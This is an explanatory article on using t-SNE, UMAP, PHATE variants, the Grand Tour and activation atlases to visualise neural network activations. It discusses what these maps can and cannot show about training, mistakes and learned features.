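The weight of the link between two vectors may depend on which one we start from. UMAP combines the two weights $s$ and $t$ into $s+t-st$, so 0.4 and 0.5 become 0.7. If $s$ and $t$ were the probabilities that two independent links exist, this would be the probability that at least one of them does. McInnes and colleagues call the result a fuzzy graph, because each link belongs to it to a degree between 0 and 1.

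On the map, the similarity of two dots at distance $d$ is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+a\,d^{2b}}.$$

The user sets a minimum distance, and the program fits $a$ and $b$ so that the curve stays close to 1 up to that distance and then decays roughly exponentially. By default, $a$ is about 1.6 and $b$ is about 0.9. Setting both to 1 gives the curve that t-SNE uses.

The stated objective is the cross-entropy between the link weights and the map similarities, added up over all pairs. A pair with link weight $v$ and map similarity $w$ contributes

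$$v\log\frac{v}{w}+(1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-w}.$$

The first term penalises linked vectors that are far apart on the map, and the second penalises unlinked vectors that are close together. As written, the loss penalises the two mistakes equally. A pair with a full link but a similarity of 0.1 on the map adds 2.3 to the loss, and so does an unlinked pair with a similarity of 0.9.

Computing the second term for every pair would be slow, so the program samples pairs instead. In each round, it selects each link with a probability equal to its weight. For each selected link, it pulls the two linked dots together, then pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen dots (five by default). The steps shrink to zero over the run.

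### The shortcut changes the objective

This sampling saves time, but it also weakens the repulsion. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) works out what the program minimises on average. The attraction is as intended, but the repulsion between two unlinked dots has a weight of roughly $m\log_2(k)/n$ instead of 1, where $m$ is the number of random dots per link. For 70,000 vectors and the default settings, this weight is about 0.0003.

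They then ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and started the program from the correct layout. It squeezed the ring almost to a thin line. Under the stated objective, this result had a loss of about 70,000, while a layout with all the dots spread far apart had a loss of about 63,000, so the program was minimising something else. Thin threads on a UMAP map may therefore come from the method. In another test, on data from worm cells, Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the link weights and got a map that was about as good. The map seems to depend heavily on which vectors are neighbours and very little on how strong the link weights are.

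### What the settings do

t-SNE's perplexity and UMAP's number of neighbours both control how far each vector's neighbourhood reaches. A small value shows fine detail but tends to break the map into many small pieces, while a large value makes broad structure easier to see but blurs fine detail. McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on random points spread evenly through a cube and found that low values produced structure that the data didn't have. They compare this to seeing constellations among the stars, and advise particular care with fewer than 500 samples.

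The minimum distance only affects how tightly dots can pack on the page. McInnes and colleagues consider it essentially a matter of appearance. A low value gives dense clumps and a higher one spreads the dots out so they are easier to see, but the graph is the same either way.

de Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several values of the settings that determine what the map can show, such as perplexity, and leaving technical ones, such as those for the optimisation, at their defaults. They also advise making maps with more than one method, and stating in print which values were tried.

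### How different are the two methods?

t-SNE and UMAP follow closely corresponding steps, although their original papers make them look unrelated by deriving t-SNE from probability and UMAP from topology.

| Step | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a neighbour | Gaussian in the distance | Exponential in the distance beyond the nearest neighbour |
| Reach | Perplexity, usually 30 | Number of neighbours, usually 15 |
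| Combining two directions | Average | $s+t-st$ |
| Similarity on the map | $1/(1+d^2)$, divided by the sum over all pairs | $1/(1+a\,d^{2b})$, not divided |
| Repulsion | From all dots, often approximated | From a few random dots |

Most of these differences hardly affect the map. Böhm and colleagues replaced the neighbour strengths in both methods with equal strengths for all pairs in which at least one vector was among the other's 15 nearest, and zero for all other pairs. The maps stayed almost the same. The balance between attraction and repulsion had a much larger effect. When they multiplied the attraction in t-SNE by 4 on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the clusters shrank, the white space grew and the map resembled UMAP's. At 30 times the usual attraction, the clusters joined up. In general, stronger repulsion was better for showing separate clusters and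 stronger attraction for showing continuous paths.

*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) explains why UMAP draws tighter clusters than t-SNE. t-SNE divides its map similarities by their actual sum, which is typically 50 to 100 times the number of vectors, or 3.5 to 7 million for MNIST. UMAP's sampling has much the same effect as dividing by a fixed number, the count of all pairs divided by $m$, which is about 490 million for MNIST. Linked dots have to sit much closer together for the similarities to reach such a large total. By adjusting this number, Damrich and colleagues could move the map smoothly from one that looked like t-SNE's to one that looked like UMAP's. So when a UMAP map shows tighter clusters than a t-SNE map of the same activations, the difference comes from the methods rather than the network.

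Another drawback of random sampling is that it seldom pushes a dot away from unrelated dots right beside it, because most randomly chosen dots are far away. Lambert and colleagues argue that this lets unrelated dots drift into a neighbourhood on a UMAP map.

Speed used to be a strong reason to choose UMAP. In 2018 tests by McInnes and colleagues, UMAP mapped MNIST in 87 seconds, while a standard version of t-SNE took 1,450 seconds and a faster version took 292. According to de Bodt and colleagues, current versions of t-SNE can handle tens of millions of vectors, so speed alone is now rarely enough reason to choose one method over the other.

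### What a dot's position means

Unlike PCA axes, the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no weights that tie them to neurons. Both methods' objectives depend only on the distances between dots, so we can rotate the finished map by any angle, or flip it, without changing the value of either objective. A dot's position on the left or at the top therefore means nothing in itself. De Bodt and colleagues suggest leaving out tick marks and labels such as "t-SNE 1", and using the same scale on both axes to avoid stretching the map. They also warn against interpreting the distances between clusters.

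The starting layout matters because the objective has many local minima, arrangements that no small step can improve. Two random starts can produce maps with the same clusters in different places. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the result varied little from run to run, and they accepted the local minima in return for a better objective. But a reader who sees only one run can't tell which parts of the layout would recur in another.

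Many programs now start from an informative layout instead. UMAP normally computes one from the graph, and t-SNE often uses a PCA plot. McInnes and colleagues suggested that UMAP keeps more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE does. Damrich and Hamprecht cite later work by Kobak and Linderman that attributes the difference to the starting layout and finds that t-SNE improves in the same way when it has a similar start. A fixed start also makes repeated runs look alike, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between runs with independent starts.

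Standard t-SNE and UMAP adjust all the positions together instead of producing a formula that turns an activation vector into a position, so each position depends on the whole dataset. Suppose we add a fourth vector, D, to the earlier example, also at squared distance 1 from A. At the same width, B's probability drops from 0.953 to 0.488, although neither A nor B has changed. The program then has to find new widths, and in t-SNE the sum that divides every similarity also changes.

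The choice of inputs can reshape the map. When Lambert and colleagues took two samples of different sizes from the same S-shaped sheet, the two t-SNE maps had very little in common. When they sampled one half of the sheet ten times less often, t-SNE shrank that half and, at some settings, separated it from the rest. On a map of activations, the region for a rare kind of input could look small or isolated for the same reason.

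Bergam and colleagues found that adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. t-SNE correctly separated their two high-dimensional clusters until they added a point at the average of all the data. In many dimensions, randomly scattered points are all about the same distance apart, but their average is only about 0.7 times that distance from each of them. The added point was therefore likely to be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.

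We can add a steered activation vector to an existing PCA plot and see how far steering moved it. To do this with standard t-SNE, we would have to run the program again, and the other dots would move too. For the same reason, we can't compare positions between separate maps of two layers, or of one layer before and after training. Some versions of t-SNE and UMAP train a small neural network to compute the positions, so they can place new vectors on an existing map.

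## What do hidden-layer plots reveal about training and mistakes?

A two-dimensional map of a layer's activations is one way to check on training. If an image classifier has learned to tell digits apart, its activation vectors for 3s should form one cluster and those for 5s another. The vectors for images it misclassifies should lie in or near the wrong cluster. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), was an early systematic study of what such maps show.

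They used three collections of small images: MNIST's handwritten digits, SVHN's photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10's photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained two networks on each collection. One was fully connected, with four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 1,000 neurons each. The other was convolutional, which means it applied the same neurons to every patch of an image. They then took 2,000 test images from each collection, recorded the activation vectors at a hidden layer, and drew a t-SNE map of the vectors.

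The neighbourhood hit measures how well a map separates the classes. For each dot, we find the six nearest dots and calculate the share that belong to the same class, then average these shares over all the dots. For example, if a dot represents the digit 3 and four of its six nearest dots do too, it scores 67%. Ten equally common classes scattered at random would give an average of about 10%.

### Clusters without learning

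| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% | |
| MNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | |
| MNIST | The same layer, trained | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% | |
| SVHN | Fully connected, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | 67% | 77.38% |
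| SVHN | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

Rauber and colleagues found that MNIST digits form clear clusters in a t-SNE map of a network's activations even before training, when its weights are random. They had expected this map to be much worse than a map of the raw pixels. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so the clusters must come from the activations. The network is most likely passing on structure that was already in the images. Two 1s that share most of their dark pixels will produce similar weighted sums at every neuron, whatever the weights are.

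Visible clusters are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned anything. We also need a map of the same network before training, and preferably one of the raw input. On MNIST, training raised the neighbourhood hit by 14.6 points over the untrained network but only 9.2 over the raw pixels. The rise from 20.94% to 67% on the house numbers is much better evidence of learning. The figures for the first and last hidden layers also suggest that the trained network separates the digits layer by layer.

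The neighbourhood hit is not a substitute for accuracy, though. The fully connected network on SVHN and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 are about equally accurate, but their neighbourhood hits differ by almost 14 points. Rauber and colleagues point out that poor separation on a map doesn't necessarily mean the classes are hard to tell apart.

### Misplaced dots and wrong answers

On the map of the trained MNIST network, a few dots lie in the wrong cluster, and several of them are images the network misclassifies. One is a 3 that could be mistaken for a 5. It lies among the 5s, and the network classifies it as a 5. On the CIFAR-10 map, most of the errors are in the middle, where the classes overlap.

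This is less surprising than it looks, because the output layer works only from the last hidden layer, so an image whose activation vector is close to those of many 5s will usually be classified as a 5. The map still helps people choose which images to inspect. The convolutional network made only two errors on the SVHN training images that Rauber and colleagues plotted, and when they inspected those two images, they found that one had the wrong label.

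A dot can also be in an odd place when the network classifies the image correctly. Two correctly classified 7s from the same training set lay beside a cluster of 1s, which they resembled. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the output layer had learned to compensate for these particular images, and might fail on similar ones it hadn't seen. That is worth testing, but two dots are little evidence, and the researchers warn that another t-SNE run might not produce the same outliers.

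### A split that nobody had labelled

The most useful discovery came from the house-number images, where each digit formed two clusters on the convolutional network's map. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other, a difference that isn't in the labels.

The researchers guessed that the networks would do better if they ignored whether a digit was dark or light. They converted each image to a greyscale picture of its edges, in which a dark 3 and a light 3 look much the same, and trained the networks again. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network (1,030 more test images classified correctly) and by 0.65 points for the convolutional one.

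The map led to a change that worked, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the map alone. It isn't quite proof, because edge pictures also discard colour and gradual shading. The split may also be left over from the input, like the digit clusters in the untrained MNIST network, since a dark digit and a light one differ in almost every pixel. Utrecht University's *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, a short web summary of the study, instead describes the split as something useless that the network learned. A map of the untrained SVHN network, coloured by brightness instead of by digit, would help to settle whether the split was learned.

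### Can people spot a bad network?

Draganov and Dohn (2023), in *Unexplainable Explanations*, list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP maps to check that a network is extracting the right features. As a counterexample, they made maps of four networks partway through training on MNIST. Three were over 90% accurate and the fourth was about 70% accurate. Draganov and Dohn showed the maps to colleagues in their department and asked which network was the bad one. About half of the answers were right.

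Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the maps may have helped a little. But the test was informal, and Draganov and Dohn don't say how many people took part. If two out of four people chose correctly, guessing would do at least as well 26% of the time, compared with about 1% if ten out of twenty did. Everyone also judged the same four networks, on a dataset where even raw pixels form clusters. Still, if maps were a good check on training, a 20-point gap in accuracy should have been easy to see.

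A plot of a hidden layer may not reveal the network's mistakes, because the network's answer also depends on later layers. For example, images of the digit 1 could form a clear, separate cluster on the plot even if the output layer classifies all of them as 7s.

### Watching one digit being learned

Something like this can happen temporarily during normal training. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) recorded the activations of an MNIST classifier over 99 epochs, or passes through the training images. The network's average error fell steadily except around epochs 14 and 21, when it levelled off before dropping again. This was because the network learned eight of the digits early on but didn't start to recognise 1s until epoch 14 or 7s until epoch 21, as separate error curves for each digit show.

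This abrupt change was hard to see on t-SNE and UMAP maps of the output layer. Dynamic t-SNE, a version designed to keep successive maps consistent, didn't make it obvious either. On the UMAP maps, the 1s moved from a cluster at the bottom at epoch 13 to a new tentacle at epoch 14, but all the other dots moved too, because each position depends on the whole dataset. Even after epoch 30, when the network had begun to settle, the t-SNE and UMAP maps differed considerably from one epoch to the next.

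Li and colleagues used the Grand Tour instead, a technique from 1985 that slowly rotates the cloud of activation vectors until the viewer has seen every possible linear projection. To compare two epochs, they stop the rotation and replace the old vectors with the new ones. As on a PCA plot with fixed axes, a dot moves only if its vector changes, and never farther than the vector does. In a suitable view, the 1s move to their own corner at epoch 14 and the 7s to theirs at epoch 21.

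Li and colleagues call the underlying principle data-visual correspondence. The picture should change as much as the data does, so that a small change on the screen means a small change in the activations and a large one means a large change. A single linear view meets only half of this requirement, because it doesn't show large changes in the directions it leaves out. Rotating the view is meant to reveal them.

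The comparison favours the Grand Tour because the output layer has only ten numbers, each with a known meaning, and the error curves for the separate digits had already shown the late learning. A layer with thousands of neurons has far too many views to watch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that wide layers are a problem, and they say that t-SNE and UMAP may be better for finding clusters.

### Confusion between two classes or three

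The output layer here is a softmax layer. It turns the network's scores for the ten classes into positive numbers $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ that add up to 1, and each number is the network's confidence in one class. If $h_i$ is the place where an image would land when the network is certain of class $i$, then any image lands at

$$y=\sum_i p_i h_i,$$

which is a weighted average of those ten places. Li and colleagues let the user drag the points $h_i$ around the screen to set up a view.

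Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes. Suppose we place three of its classes at the corners of a triangle, with sandals at (0, 0), sneakers at (1, 0) and ankle boots at (0.5, 0.87). If the network gives an image a probability of one half for sandal and one half for sneaker, the image lands at (0.5, 0), the middle of an edge. If it gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, the image lands in the centre, at (0.5, 0.29).

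In the trained network, the footwear dots lay near the edges of the triangle, with few in the centre or along the edge between sandals and ankle boots. So the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time, and one of them was nearly always sneakers. The dots for pullovers, coats and shirts filled their whole triangle, so the network often confused all three. UMAP separated the three kinds of shoe, but its maps didn't show the difference between the three-way confusion at epochs 5 and 10 and the two-way confusions that came later.

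A single view can mislead here too. If the triangle is centred on the origin and drawn as large as possible, the points for the other seven classes all fall exactly at its centre, so an image that the network confidently classifies as a T-shirt would look like a three-way confusion between pullover, coat and shirt. Rotating the view separates the two cases.

Li and colleagues also tracked 89 images of 8s as they altered them in small steps until the network classified them as 0s. In the softmax layer, the altered images ended up in the corner for 0s, but in the layer just before it, they stopped near the boundary between 8 and 0, away from the real 0s. Softmax hides this difference because it turns any large lead in score into a confidence near 100%. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The altered images are therefore much easier to detect in the layer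 before softmax.

### Maps with one dot per neuron

Rauber and colleagues also drew maps in which each dot is a neuron. They calculated the correlation $r$ between every pair of neurons over the test images and set the distance between them to $1-|r|$. Two neurons that always rise and fall together are at distance 0, as are two that always move in opposite directions. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the dots so that they matched all these distances as closely as possible.

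In a trained MNIST network, the neurons that best distinguished 8s from other digits lay close together on the map, whereas before training they were scattered. Rauber and colleagues conclude that training creates groups of neurons that work together. The comparison with the untrained network is convincing, but the map doesn't show that the neurons work together. Any two neurons that respond strongly to 8s and weakly to everything else will be correlated, whether or not the network needs both.

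The map of neurons and the map of images are more informative together. On the SVHN neuron map, neuron 460 belonged to the group that best distinguished 3s. When Rauber and colleagues coloured the map of images by that neuron's activation, they found that it was strongly active for only one of the two clusters of 3s, the one with light backgrounds. It was also strongly active for a 5 that looks like a 3.

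### Following neurons through training

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced M-PHATE, which shows how a neuron's role changes during training, as neither of the other two kinds of map does. Each dot is one neuron at one epoch, so a network with 192 neurons trained for 300 epochs gives 57,600 dots, and each neuron traces a path across the map.

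The program first records each neuron's activations on a fixed sample of images. It subtracts the neuron's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that only the pattern of high and low activations counts. If $T_{\tau,i}$ is the resulting list for neuron $i$ at epoch $\tau$, the strength of the link between two dots is

$$K\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\big)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left(-\lVert T_{\tau,i}-T_{\tau,j}\rVert^{\alpha}/\sigma_{\tau,i}^{\alpha}\right) & \text{same epoch}\\ \exp\!\left(-\lVert T_{\tau,i}-T_{\upsilon,i}\rVert^{2}/\epsilon^{2}\right) & \text{same neuron}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

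The widths $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ set how quickly links weaken with distance, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply links within an epoch cut off. Neuron 5 at epoch 10, for example, has links to other neurons at epoch 10 and to itself at other epochs, but no direct link to neuron 8 at epoch 20. An existing method, PHATE, then treats the links as steps in a random walk. It puts two dots close together if walks that start from them tend to reach the same dots.

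Gigante and colleagues tested the method on one MNIST network with three layers of 64 neurons. They checked how many of each neuron's ten nearest neighbours in the activation data were still among its ten nearest on the map. They did this first for different neurons at the same epoch, then for the same neuron at different epochs. They also measured how closely the speed of the dots followed changes in the network's error.

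| Method | Neighbours kept, same epoch | Neighbours kept, same neuron | Correlation with change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| t-SNE using M-PHATE's links | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary PHATE | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

Each neuron has 191 others to be compared with at the same epoch, so a random arrangement would keep about 0.05 of its neighbours there. Ordinary t-SNE did hardly better than that. M-PHATE did best, but it still lost about three-quarters of those neighbours. A reader can trust a neuron's path on the map much more than which other neurons lie beside it. M-PHATE also has an advantage over methods without its links, because the links were designed to favour the two relations that the test measures. t-SNE with the same links is a fairer comparison, and M-PHATE still does better.

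Gigante and colleagues also trained networks on five pairs of digits, one pair after another, to study how networks forget earlier tasks. They grouped the neurons on the map before and after each switch and measured how closely the groupings agreed. Across nine combinations of task type and training method, lower agreement went with higher final error, with a correlation of about −0.94. Much of this correlation comes from the hardest type of task, where agreement was low and error was high. If we compare only rankings, the correlation weakens to about −0.68. On the easiest type, the training method with the lowest agreement had the lowest error.

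M-PHATE doesn't handle recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a state forward, because their neurons' activations also change within each sequence. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) extended it in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*. Their method, MM-PHATE, plots a dot for each neuron at each time step and epoch. They first tested it on artificial data built so that the state settles to a fixed point in early epochs and circles in a loop in later ones. MM-PHATE showed the later epochs as one shared loop, while PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mainly showed the loop getting bigger.

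Xie and colleagues then trained a 20-neuron recurrent network to identify the direction of a monkey's reach from its brain activity. MM-PHATE kept 62% of each neuron's five nearest neighbours within a time step, compared with 44% for t-SNE and 29% for UMAP. Picking five of the other 19 neurons at random would keep about 26%. The other methods received the same activations as a plain table that didn't mark which rows belonged to the same neuron or time step, so part of MM-PHATE's lead may come from the extra information. Xie and colleagues didn't compare its score with M-PHATE's, since the two methods plot different things.

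Evidence from outside the map is more persuasive. On the MM-PHATE map, the neurons spread out at late time steps between about epochs 30 and 90, as accuracy improved. Over much the same period, probes became better at reading the direction of reach from late states than from early ones. After epoch 90, the neurons also spread out at early time steps, but the probes got no better there. The network was also overfitting at this stage, that is, fitting its training examples in ways that didn't carry over to new ones. So spread on the map doesn't by itself measure useful information.

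### Watching a language model develop

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to follow a small language model through training, mapping measurements called susceptibilities instead of activations. The model has 16 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Wang and colleagues changed each head's weights slightly and measured how the error on a particular token, relative to the average error, varied with the model's overall error. This gave 16 susceptibilities for each token in its context, which are plotted together as one dot on the map.

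The map is long and thin because a single axis accounts for 95% of the variance at the end of training. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 it thickens, as tokens that continue a repeated phrase separate from the rest. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the attention heads responsible for continuing repetitions develop at around that time.

It also showed a cluster of spaces that follow other spaces breaking away from the main body and later forming a new structure, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". Tokens farther along the fin tend to have more spaces before them. The cluster stayed separate when they raised UMAP's number of neighbours from 45 to 125, and maps from four training runs had a similar overall structure. Average susceptibilities, calculated without UMAP, also changed with the number of preceding spaces. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned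 to count spaces, but they have not worked out how.

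## How can a map show what a network recognises in each region?

A map of plain dots shows which activation vectors are similar, but not what they have in common. Rauber and colleagues, for example, had to look through the underlying images to explain their double clusters of house numbers.

We can draw each input image in place of its dot, as Andrej Karpathy did in 2014. But a photograph contains many things, so if one part of the map is full of dogs on lawns, we can't tell whether the network grouped the pictures by the dogs, the fur or the grass. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the activation atlas, which replaces the dots in each part of the map with a synthetic image computed from their activation vectors.

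### Making an image from activations

Feature visualisation produces these images. To find out what a neuron responds to, a program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase that activation. After many steps, the image contains a pattern that activates the neuron strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue that this method separates the patterns that cause a neuron to fire from those that merely tend to appear alongside them in photographs.

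Without further constraints, the procedure produces noise and fine repeating patterns that don't occur in real photographs. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly and at random before each step, so that a pattern has to produce the intended activations in many positions. A third is to use a second model, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

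A single image can also give too narrow an idea of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues generated an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When they generated several images that had to differ from one another, some showed the texture of fur without any eyes. Photographs that activated the neuron were also consistent with a response to fur texture, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

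An atlas needs an image for a whole activation vector $v$, not for one neuron. The program therefore looks for an image whose own activation vector $h$ points the same way as $v$. It could maximise the dot product $h\cdot v$, but that also grows when $h$ simply gets longer. Carter and colleagues put more weight on the angle by maximising

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}},$$

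which is the dot product multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the target is [2, 0, 1.5], from the toy network. One candidate image produces exactly that vector, and another produces [5, 5, 0]. The dot products are 6.25 and 10, so the second image would win with $n=0$. Its cosine is only 0.57, however, so with $n=1$ its score falls to 5.7 and the first image wins.

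### Building the atlas

Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen training images through InceptionV1. From each image they kept the activation vector of one random patch, avoiding the edges. They used UMAP to place the million vectors on a plane and drew a grid over the result. For each grid cell, they averaged its vectors and synthesised an image for the average. They could also scale each cell's image by the number of vectors in the cell.

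Each cell also has a label, the class that its vectors support most. To find it, the program estimates how much an activation vector $h$ contributes to the logit for class $c$, which is the network's score for that class before softmax:

$$h\cdot\nabla_{h}\,\mathrm{logit}_c.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h}\,\mathrm{logit}_c$ lists how fast the score for class $c$ rises with each neuron's activation. If neurons D and E in the toy network were the scores for two classes, the gradient for D would be its weights, (1, 2, −1), and the vector [2, 0, 1.5] would contribute 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 to D's score. It would contribute 2.5 to E's score, so the label would be E.

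These contributions are exact for the toy network and for InceptionV1's last layer before the output, because the scores are weighted sums of the layer's activations. For earlier layers they are approximate, because the formula treats all later computation as linear. The program averages the estimates over all the vectors in a cell. In early layers the averages are small and the labels fairly arbitrary, since a simple texture is weak evidence for a class without its surroundings.

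In the atlas of a middle layer, the images change gradually from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and finally water. Other regions contain text, people, and fruit sorted mainly by colour. Cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish" and "stingray", so the network apparently treats water as evidence for sea animals.

Atlases of different layers suggest how the network combines simpler patterns. In the middle layer, sand and water occupy separate regions, and both support the class "sandbar". In the last layer, a single image contains both sand and water. For "fireboat", a fairly late layer has separate regions for windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" more strongly than they support "fireboat".

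Readers can follow paths across an atlas, such as one from water, across a beach, to rocky cliffs. Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the finished map, and say they don't know what the paths look like in activation space.

### From a baseball to a shark

An atlas can also cover a single class, for example by keeping only the activation vectors that support that class more than any other. In the announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the atlas for "red fox" shows pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. These backgrounds may help the network recognise foxes in the training images, but they could mislead it about a fox in a kitchen.

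To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues set each activation vector's horizontal position by the difference between its contributions to the two classes, and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. A vector's horizontal position on this map therefore shows which class it contributes to more.

When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the images on the shark side looked like a baseball. The class it supported most was "baseball". They guessed that one detector responded to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

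Other comparisons led to similar experiments. The network seemed to use a detector for steam locomotives to recognise a scuba diver's air tank. In a comparison of "wok" with "frying pan", noodles appeared on the "wok" side but closer to the middle, and adding them to a picture of a frying pan had less effect.

In a wider test, they tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. This rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best corner and the most effective size for each image. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether it worked only by covering up the original object.

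This is good evidence that a person can use an atlas to predict a mistake they would otherwise have had little reason to look for. But Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they warn that many comparisons don't lead to a working patch, so the success rate applies to hand-picked patches. They also say that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably, and that a systematic search would probably find more weaknesses than browsing an atlas.

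The explanation is less certain than the effect. The experiment recorded how the network's answer changed with the image, but not what happened inside the network. Stitching and teeth might activate different neurons that both raise the score for "great white shark". A more direct test would be to suppress the suspected combination of neurons and see whether the baseball still changes the answer.

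### What the atlas leaves out

An atlas can show only activation vectors from the images in its sample. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, but adding more doesn't help if the sample lacks the relevant kind of image. The synthetic people in their atlas have rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

The atlas also loses information about how patterns combine. A network can combine hundreds of neurons in an enormous number of ways, but the atlas shows only the combinations that occurred in the sample, not how the network would respond to new ones. As with other UMAP maps, we can't align the atlases of two layers, or learn much by comparing those of two slightly different networks.

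The result depends on UMAP's settings and the size of the grid cells. Large cells can hide what a minority of their vectors represent. If 90 vectors in a cell represent fur and 10 represent printed text, the average is weighted nine to one towards fur, and the image will probably show fur. Carter and colleagues partly deal with this by using smaller cells as the viewer zooms in.

Clustering the original vectors seems safer than using a grid, because a method such as k-means groups vectors that are close together in activation space, while a grid cell groups vectors that UMAP happened to put close together on the page. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods, but thought the resulting images looked worse and were harder to interpret, a judgement they describe as subjective. A grid also made it easy to zoom without rearranging the map. They leave the choice of method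 open, which seems right, since an image can be easy to interpret without being a faithful summary.

### Can we trust the synthetic images?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make feature visualisation produce almost any image. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs even though its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. When they rewired every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

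The test on the unaltered network is more important, because few researchers have to worry about sabotage. It compared InceptionV1's activations for an image synthesised for each class with its activations for real photographs. If the synthetic cat image is a good guide to how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

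Geirhos and colleagues tested images made for single output units, whereas an atlas image has to match a whole activation vector at a hidden layer, so their result may not apply as strongly to atlases. Still, an atlas image could produce the right vector even if the earlier layers process it differently from a natural image. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to generate ideas, not to confirm them. The baseball experiment fits that advice, because the idea came from a synthetic image and was then tested on real photographs.

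*VITAL* (2025) describes a method for generating synthetic images whose activations are distributed like those of real images, and people in two user studies found the results easier to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses real images instead, because synthetic ones are often unlike anything in the training data. It represents each neuron by the image patches that activate it most, cropped to the relevant part. CLIP, a separate model that handles both images and text, turns each patch into a vector, and the average of these vectors becomes the neuron's position. Researchers can then search for neurons by typing a word. However, two neurons are close together when CLIP gives their patches similar vectors, and the network under study may use those neurons differently.

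### An atlas for language

Words are harder to synthesise than images because a program can't change a word in tiny steps, as it can the colour of a pixel. *VISTA* (White, 2024) used existing text instead. It started with 200,000 image captions and a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For one feature at a time, it selected the 4,000 captions that most activated that feature and arranged them with UMAP. An image generator then produced a single large panorama, using the captions in each area as instructions.

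The pictures make it easier to notice groups of captions worth examining. Unlike the pictures in an activation atlas, they aren't evidence of what the language model represents, because they come from the image generator.

Another language model had labelled one feature as being about muscles. Part of the panorama showed muscular bodies, but about 40% of the captions had nothing to do with muscles. These captions clustered around words such as "musical", "mustache", "mystic" and "mossy", which share only their first letter. White concludes that certain words beginning with "m" also activate the feature weakly.

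The label may still be right. If only a few hundred captions mentioned muscles, the top 4,000 would have to include many that barely activated the feature. A label based on the strongest examples would miss these weaker ones, which would take up much of a map of all 4,000.

The disagreement was greater for a feature labelled "legal or financial obligations". White found no captions about money, but many that joined two alternatives or opposites, such as "a dramatic sunset or sunrise". White acknowledges that this may be because image captions differ from the text on which the original label was based. A third feature, for food ingredients, matched its label well.

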